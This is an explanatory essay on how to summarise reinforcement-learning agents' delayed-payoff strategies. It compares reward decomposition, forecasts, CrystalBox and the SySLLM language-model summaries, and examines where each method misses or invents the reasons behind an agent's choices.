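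The importance score doesn't reveal the problem, because the estimated values include rewards expected after the recording ends but leave out the tolls already paid. Halfway along the road, even the impatient agent would choose to continue, so both agents rate that point above the end of the other trip. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the loss was worthwhile.

A summary can compare an agent's choice with another action that the same agent could have taken, so it doesn't always need a second agent. Clifford F and colleagues made this comparison by forcing an agent off its path. Towers used forecasts to make it in Seaquest, a submarine game, subtracting the expected rewards for firing from those for waiting. The forecasts differed briefly and then became almost the same, which suggests that waiting would only delay a reward.

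The same subtraction concisely describes the sacrifice at the toll road's entrance. Entering instead of taking the point changes the undiscounted rewards by −2 at the first step, −1 at each of the next 19, and +50 at the last. The −2 combines the toll and the rejected point. Both forecasts start from the same state and differ only in the first action, so they also link the loss to the gain by showing that the agent expects to get the prize only if it enters.

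### An expected prize may not exist

The main weakness of these explanations is that they rely on the agent's estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose an agent takes a road because it expects a prize of 50 at the end, but the prize is only 5. Its reward bars and its list of future rewards would look exactly like those of an agent that correctly expected 50. They would explain why the agent took the road, but they wouldn't show that it will never get the gain it expected.

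Anderson and colleagues found that their own agent wrongly expected large penalties for hitting friendly units, even when it was attacking enemies. After training, it appeared to hit friends only when it had no other option. They traced the error to a learning method that estimates returns while the agent is still exploring and so sometimes acting at random. The participant who explained why the agent sought damage had described its reasoning well, but the agent was giving too much weight to the penalty it was trying to avoid.

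Reward bars can also help expose errors. Only eight participants pointed out that the agent expected penalties when it should not have, and all eight had seen the bars. A single Q-value combining all reward types would not have shown the unlikely penalty separately.

CrystalBox handles the mistaken toll-road agent differently, because it learns from the rewards that followed the agent's actions. After enough trips, its forecast for entering would show 1.8 for the prize instead of 17.9, and a total return of −11.0. This would show that the plan fails, but not why the agent chose it. The agent's own forecast would explain the choice, and comparing the two forecasts would reveal the mistake. CrystalBox's forecast can also be wrong, especially in situations missing from its training data.

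Viewers can check a forecast more simply by watching a recording. Towers made videos that update the expected rewards at every step, showing them move like waves towards the present. On the toll road, the prize would move one place closer with each toll, and viewers could see whether it arrived. The maker of a summary could also use the forecast to decide how long the clip should be. If the largest reward is expected at step 21, the clip should run at least to that step, so that viewers see the outcome.

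### What each method needs

These methods require more than a set of recordings, and some require changes to the agent itself.

| Method | Access to the agent | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Reward bars | train it with separate Q-values | a reward function that divides into meaningful types |
| Forecast by time | retrain its value estimates | a simulator, or stored experience and further training |
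| CrystalBox | run its finished policy | a simulator, recorded conditions and separate reward types |
| Disagreement summary | run both policies and read their Q-values | a simulator that can return to an earlier state |

An existing agent with an ordinary Q-value therefore cannot provide either kind of split without further training. CrystalBox is the easiest method to add to a finished agent, if the agent can still be run in a suitable simulator. If only recordings are available, a method such as EDGE can estimate which steps predict the final reward, but it cannot show what the agent expected or what another choice would have led to.

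## Can a language model write the long-term strategy down?

A language model can write a summary from recordings alone, without Q-values or retraining, if another program first puts the recordings into words. *From Actions to Words* presents one such method, SySLLM (Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models). An earlier version of the same work, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), includes the full prompt and one complete summary.

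Text has an advantage in describing delayed payoffs because one sentence can cover a trip of any length. The sentence's accuracy depends on what information the language model receives and what the model adds.

### From recordings to text

SySLLM works as follows:

1. Run the trained agent and describe every observation and action in words. The captioning program follows fixed rules, so a grid might become "a locked door ahead, a key to the left" and an action "move forward".
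2. Store the captions in a log, with the episode number and the rewards. The researchers logged 50 episodes for each agent in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles, and five for each agent in Crafter, a survival game.
3. If the log is too long for the language model to read at once, cut it into parts that do not overlap.
4. Have the model summarise each part, then summarise the summaries, and repeat this if they are still too long.
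5. Each time the model summarises something, have it write several candidates. Convert each candidate into an embedding that represents its meaning, and average the embeddings to get a centroid. Rank the candidates by their distance from the centroid and keep the one in the middle of the ranking. In the 2025 version, this was the fifth closest of ten.

The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old, so newer models might do better than the results below.

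On the 20-toll road, a log of one trip would look like this:

| Step | Caption | Rewards so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at the entrance; enters the road | 0 |
| 2 | at a toll booth; pays | −1 |
| 20 | at a toll booth; pays | −19 |
| 21 | at the prize; collects it | −20 |
| End | no action | 30 |

This preserves more of the plan than most clips do. The falling total shows the loss, the last entry shows the gain, and the episode number shows that both belong to the same trip. (The published pseudocode stops logging before the final reward arrives, but the prompt mentions a last entry with a blank action, so the actual program probably records it.)

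The log would include the point that the agent declined only if the captioning program described it, and the log has no entry for the discount factor. If the agent had trained with the shaped reward that cancels the tolls, every total would be 0 and the language model would have no loss to report.

The prompt also includes the objective. For Unlock, a puzzle in which the agent has to open a locked door, the objective given is to maximise reward by opening the door. A summary that names this objective is repeating the prompt, so it is not evidence that the model can infer an objective from behaviour.

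### Agreement with experts

To check the language model's summaries, the researchers recruited six graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning. The students watched a two-minute video of each agent assigned to them and wrote their own summaries, following the same guidelines as the model. The researchers split both sets of summaries into single claims. Recall is the share of a student's claims that appeared in the model's summary, and precision is the share of the model's claims that the student had made or accepted when asked about them. Partial matches counted as half.

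| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Mean | 0.840 | 0.839 |

Five of the 16 scores for individual agents are below 0.8, although the paper describes recall and precision as consistently above that level. The experts also differed from each other, and the summary of the goal-directed agent contained half of one expert's claims but 92% of another's.

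These scores measure agreement, and experts can miss a plan too. If neither the expert nor the language model noticed a delayed payoff, the omission wouldn't lower either score. An expert judging only from a video might also accept a plausible but wrong reason for the agent's actions.

### What people preferred and what they could identify

The researchers then had 192 participants compare the text with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, using only the three Unlock agents. Each participant watched a two-minute video of one agent, then rated a written summary and a video summary of that agent. The text got higher ratings on all eight measures, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% preferred it.

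In the second task, participants saw either a text summary or a summary made of clips, and matched it to one of three short videos. They did better than chance with both kinds, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). For the short-sighted agent, participants who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the clips.

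The preference is therefore not evidence of better understanding. Among other things, participants rated whether the summary offered insights that were not apparent from the video. A summary containing an invented motive could score well on this question, because participants had no way to check the motive.

### Did any agent have to accept a loss?

The short-sighted agent is called that because it could see only a 3 × 3 area of the grid, compared with 7 × 7 for the goal-directed agent. The name does not mean that it discounts later rewards heavily, as the impatient agent on the toll road does. Admoni and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for every trained MiniGrid agent, including this one, so a reward 70 steps away, the longest an Unlock episode can last, still has about half its weight.

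The reward rules also gave the MiniGrid agents nothing to sacrifice. According to the Farama Foundation's *Unlock* page, an agent that opens the door receives

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

and one that fails receives 0. With a limit of 70 steps, ten wasted steps reduce the final reward by 0.13. An agent that walks away from the door to fetch a key may appear to be going the wrong way, but it gives up no reward, because it cannot open the door without the key.

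The other puzzles have similar rules. In Lava Gap and Crossing, the agent has to reach a green square. According to a third-party *API Reference* for MiniGrid, stepping on this square ends the episode with a positive reward, while stepping on lava ends it with 0. The Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page lists a real loss, a penalty of 1 for hitting an obstacle, but the collision also ends the episode, so no gain can follow it.

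Crafter is the only tested environment in which an agent could lose reward first and gain more later. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) describes its rules. The agent receives 1 point the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. It loses 0.1 for each health point it loses and gains 0.1 for each one it recovers. An agent that lost three health points while defeating its first zombie would lose 0.3 before gaining 1.

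This is a small sacrifice, since all nine health points together are worth less than one achievement. In the generated summary, the resource-collecting agent "occasionally engages with zombies", but the study does not report whether it lost health in those fights or accepted the loss to get the achievement. No tested agent is known to have sacrificed health for an achievement, and the rules did not require any of them to.

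Crafter also has long plans that don't start with a loss. Hafner notes that an agent can harvest a sapling many hundreds of steps after planting it. The resource collector's episodes lasted 234.6 steps on average, and the researchers logged only five of them, so the log may contain no complete example. Hafner's best agent, trained for a million steps, ate a home-grown plant in only 0.1% of episodes, and expert human players did so in 8%.

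A better test would use behaviour that Hafner saw after training the same type of agent for 50 million steps. The agent sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit. Only the first sapling planted and the first fruit eaten count as achievements, so a summary would have to explain that the work on later saplings pays off mainly by keeping the agent fed and alive.

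### Door order and sacrificed exploration

Two claims in the generated summaries seem to describe long-term strategy. The first is that the agent in Red-Blue Doors opens the red door before the blue one, "optimizing reward accumulation". An agent that walks past the blue door to reach the red one might seem to turn down a reward now for a larger one later.

The rules do not support this reading. On the Farama Foundation's *Red Blue Door* page, the mission is to open the red door and then the blue one. Opening the blue door first ends the episode with a reward of 0, so the agent gives up nothing by walking past it. The summary correctly describes what the agent does, but the task itself specifies the order. If the prompt described the task as fully as the Unlock prompt does, it already gave the language model this order.

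The second claim is that the resource collector in Crafter "sacrifices exploration efficiency for achievement unlocking". Crafter rewards achievements and health but not exploration itself, so exploring less doesn't directly reduce the agent's reward. It could reduce its reward later, because agents have to search the map for rare resources such as iron. In that case, the agent would be taking easy achievements now and missing harder ones later, which is the opposite of accepting losses now for gains later.

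A log of the agent's own episodes is not enough to answer this, because it doesn't show what the agent would have found by exploring more. The experts agreed with most of the claims in this summary, but they had only watched a video, so their agreement is not enough either. Comparing the agent with a version that explored more would give a better answer.

### When the loss and the gain fall in different parts

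A language model may also miss a delayed payoff when the log is too long to read at once. The researchers report that this can happen with a single Crafter episode. SySLLM then has to cut the log mid-episode, and the loss may fall in one part and the gain in another. This risk is inferred from the procedure, and the researchers did not test how the cuts affect the summaries.

Suppose that the language model can read 25 steps at a time and the agent takes the road with 60 tolls and a prize of 500:

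| Part | Steps | What happens | Rewards so far, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–25 | the agent enters and pays 25 tolls | 0 |
| 2 | 26–50 | it pays 25 tolls | −25 |
| 3 | 51–61 | it pays 10 tolls and collects the prize | −50 |

Only the third part contains the gain. Its opening total of −50 shows that the agent lost points earlier, but the decision to enter is in the first part. A language model given only the first part could reasonably conclude that the agent plays badly.

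The model that combines the three summaries could still reconstruct the trip if each summary kept the episode number and the totals. But the model is prompted to report recurring patterns, and two of the three parts show only losses, so the final text might describe an agent that usually loses points and occasionally wins a prize.

Admoni and colleagues expect language models that can read longer texts to extend the method to larger environments. With such models, the text would also need fewer cuts. Another remedy is to pass information from each part to the next. Some researchers already do this for agents that are themselves language models, which build up long records while searching the web or writing software and need shorter versions to keep working. These summaries serve as memory for the agent rather than as explanations for people, but linking distant steps is a problem there too.

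In *PRInTS* (2025), for example, a model updates a running summary after every step of an information search by combining the previous summary with the current step and the latest tool result. The summary is supposed to keep the main findings and how the plan developed. *MESA* (2026) divides the record into sections, but the prompt for each section has a slot for the state carried over from earlier sections. The prompt also asks the model to mark turns where the agent changes its subgoal and to copy numbers exactly. On the toll road, either method could carry "declined 1 point, has paid 25 tolls so far" into the second part.

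Repeated updating has its own drawback, since an early detail has to survive every rewrite. If each update had a 99% chance of keeping the decision to enter, that decision would have a 55% chance of surviving 60 updates. At 95% per update, the chance would fall to 5%. The model also has to select what to keep before later events show what matters. The declined point looks like a minor detail when the agent enters the road.

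*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) measures this kind of loss directly by tracking the share of an agent's reasoning entries that remain after successive summaries. It also compares how agent systems summarise, checking for facts, decisions, plans and intent. Gemini CLI and Goose are marked for all four, but Hermes Agent is not marked for plans and OpenHands is not marked for decisions. Both gaps would matter on the toll road, where the agent decides to enter and plans to collect the prize.

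### Choosing a typical summary

SySLLM's final selection step could remove a delayed-payoff strategy even if the language model had identified it. Admoni and colleagues explain that candidate summaries near the centroid tend to be more general, while those farther away contain more specific details. As a compromise, they chose the middle of the ranking by distance.

Suppose two of ten candidate summaries mention that the agent sometimes pays tolls to reach a prize. If those two are the farthest from the centroid, SySLLM will not choose either. If the mention has no effect on a candidate's distance, the chance of choosing one of them is one in five. When the log is divided, SySLLM selects a summary for each part and then selects a final summary. Under the same assumption, a strategy that appears in only one part, and in half of the candidates at each stage, would reach the reader a quarter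 of the time. These figures are illustrative because the researchers did not report how often their candidates differed on an important point.

The selection also doesn't compare candidates with the log, so a candidate that explains the tolls correctly is no more likely to be selected than one that contains a mistake but has equally typical wording.

Long plans are easier to notice in a log because they take up more steps. Suppose that the agent takes the point in 48 episodes and enters the toll road in the other two, because only those two have a large enough prize. The two trips fill 42 of the 90 steps in the log, so the model is unlikely to overlook them completely. It may still leave them out of a summary of what the agent usually does, because they occur in only two of the 50 episodes.

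### Measuring what a summary leaves out

Checking whether experts agree cannot reveal something they all left out. *SUMONE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Random pieces of a language-model agent's record are hidden, and a second model tries to restore them from the summary. The model that wrote the summary earns a higher reward when the restoration is better and the summary is shorter. The researchers evaluated the resulting summaries on long search and software tasks.

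The test could work for other agents' logs, but hiding steps at random would give little weight to the most important steps of a repetitive plan. On the 60-toll road, "the agent pays a toll at every booth" is enough to restore 59 of the 61 steps. That summary would score 97% without mentioning the decision to enter or the prize. A better version of the test would deliberately hide those two steps. The records that Zhang and colleagues used are probably more varied, so the problem may be smaller for them.

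*The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares summarising with a simpler method that removes the agent's old observations but keeps all its reasoning and actions. It concludes that the simpler method is as efficient as having a language model write summaries. For a delayed payoff, the reasoning could be the most useful part of the record. If the agent wrote "I will pay the tolls because the prize is 50" at the entrance, that sentence would link the loss to the gain. Toll amounts that appeared only in the old observations would be lost. The agents in MiniGrid and Crafter leave no written reasoning, so SySLLM has to supply any reasons itself.

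What a reader does next can also reveal omissions. The agents in *FoldAct* (2025) write their own summaries and then act on them. If a summary leaves out critical information, performance falls, and training on the poor results leads to even worse summaries. A similar test could have people read a summary of earlier trips and then decide, like the supervisor described earlier, whether to stop the toll-road agent after ten tolls.

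### Reasons that the language model invents

A language model can also attribute a purpose to the agent that it does not have. In the preference study, one participant noticed that the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random and praised the text because it "explains why". The researchers quote this as a strength of written summaries, but they do not report checking whether the explanation was true.

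SySLLM draws each action from the probabilities in the agent's policy, so an unexpected turn may be due to chance, and nothing in the log distinguishes such a turn from a deliberate one. If it was chance, a fluent explanation would be worse than a puzzling clip, because the viewer of the clip at least knows that something is unexplained.

The sample summary that Admoni and colleagues printed contains a likely example. It describes the goal-directed agent's actions as varied and says this may be exploration, which allows the agent to discover and adapt to new paths. But the agent had finished training, and its policy depends only on what it currently observes. It could turn to bring a key into view, but it could not learn a better route by trying one. The summary wrongly presents variation as a strategy of accepting some inefficiency now to do better later.

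The same summary describes the agent's decisions as heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision and suggests that it cannot see far. The summary of the short-sighted agent makes almost the same point, although the goal-directed agent could see much more of the grid. Both summaries probably discuss vision because the researchers had prompted the model to work out the agent's field of vision and how it affected decisions. The sample summary also refers to 70 episodes, but the researchers logged 50. The number may come from the 70-step limit per episode in the prompt.

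Readers may take such descriptions more literally than the evidence allows. One participant believed the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as a rule to turn right at every wall. The agent is a neural network, so it contains no such written rule, even if it often behaves as though it did.

Admoni and colleagues suggest combining the text with clips of each pattern it describes, which could reduce invented content. For the toll road, a sentence about the whole plan and a clip of a complete trip would be more informative together than either alone. But even that clip would not confirm that the agent paid the toll because of the prize.

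The maker of the summary could test that reason by running the agent on a road that the agent knows has no prize, much like the test with the altered roads earlier. The maker would keep the explanation only if the agent takes the point. For a reason such as "the agent turns right when it meets a wall", the maker would only need to count the turns in the log.
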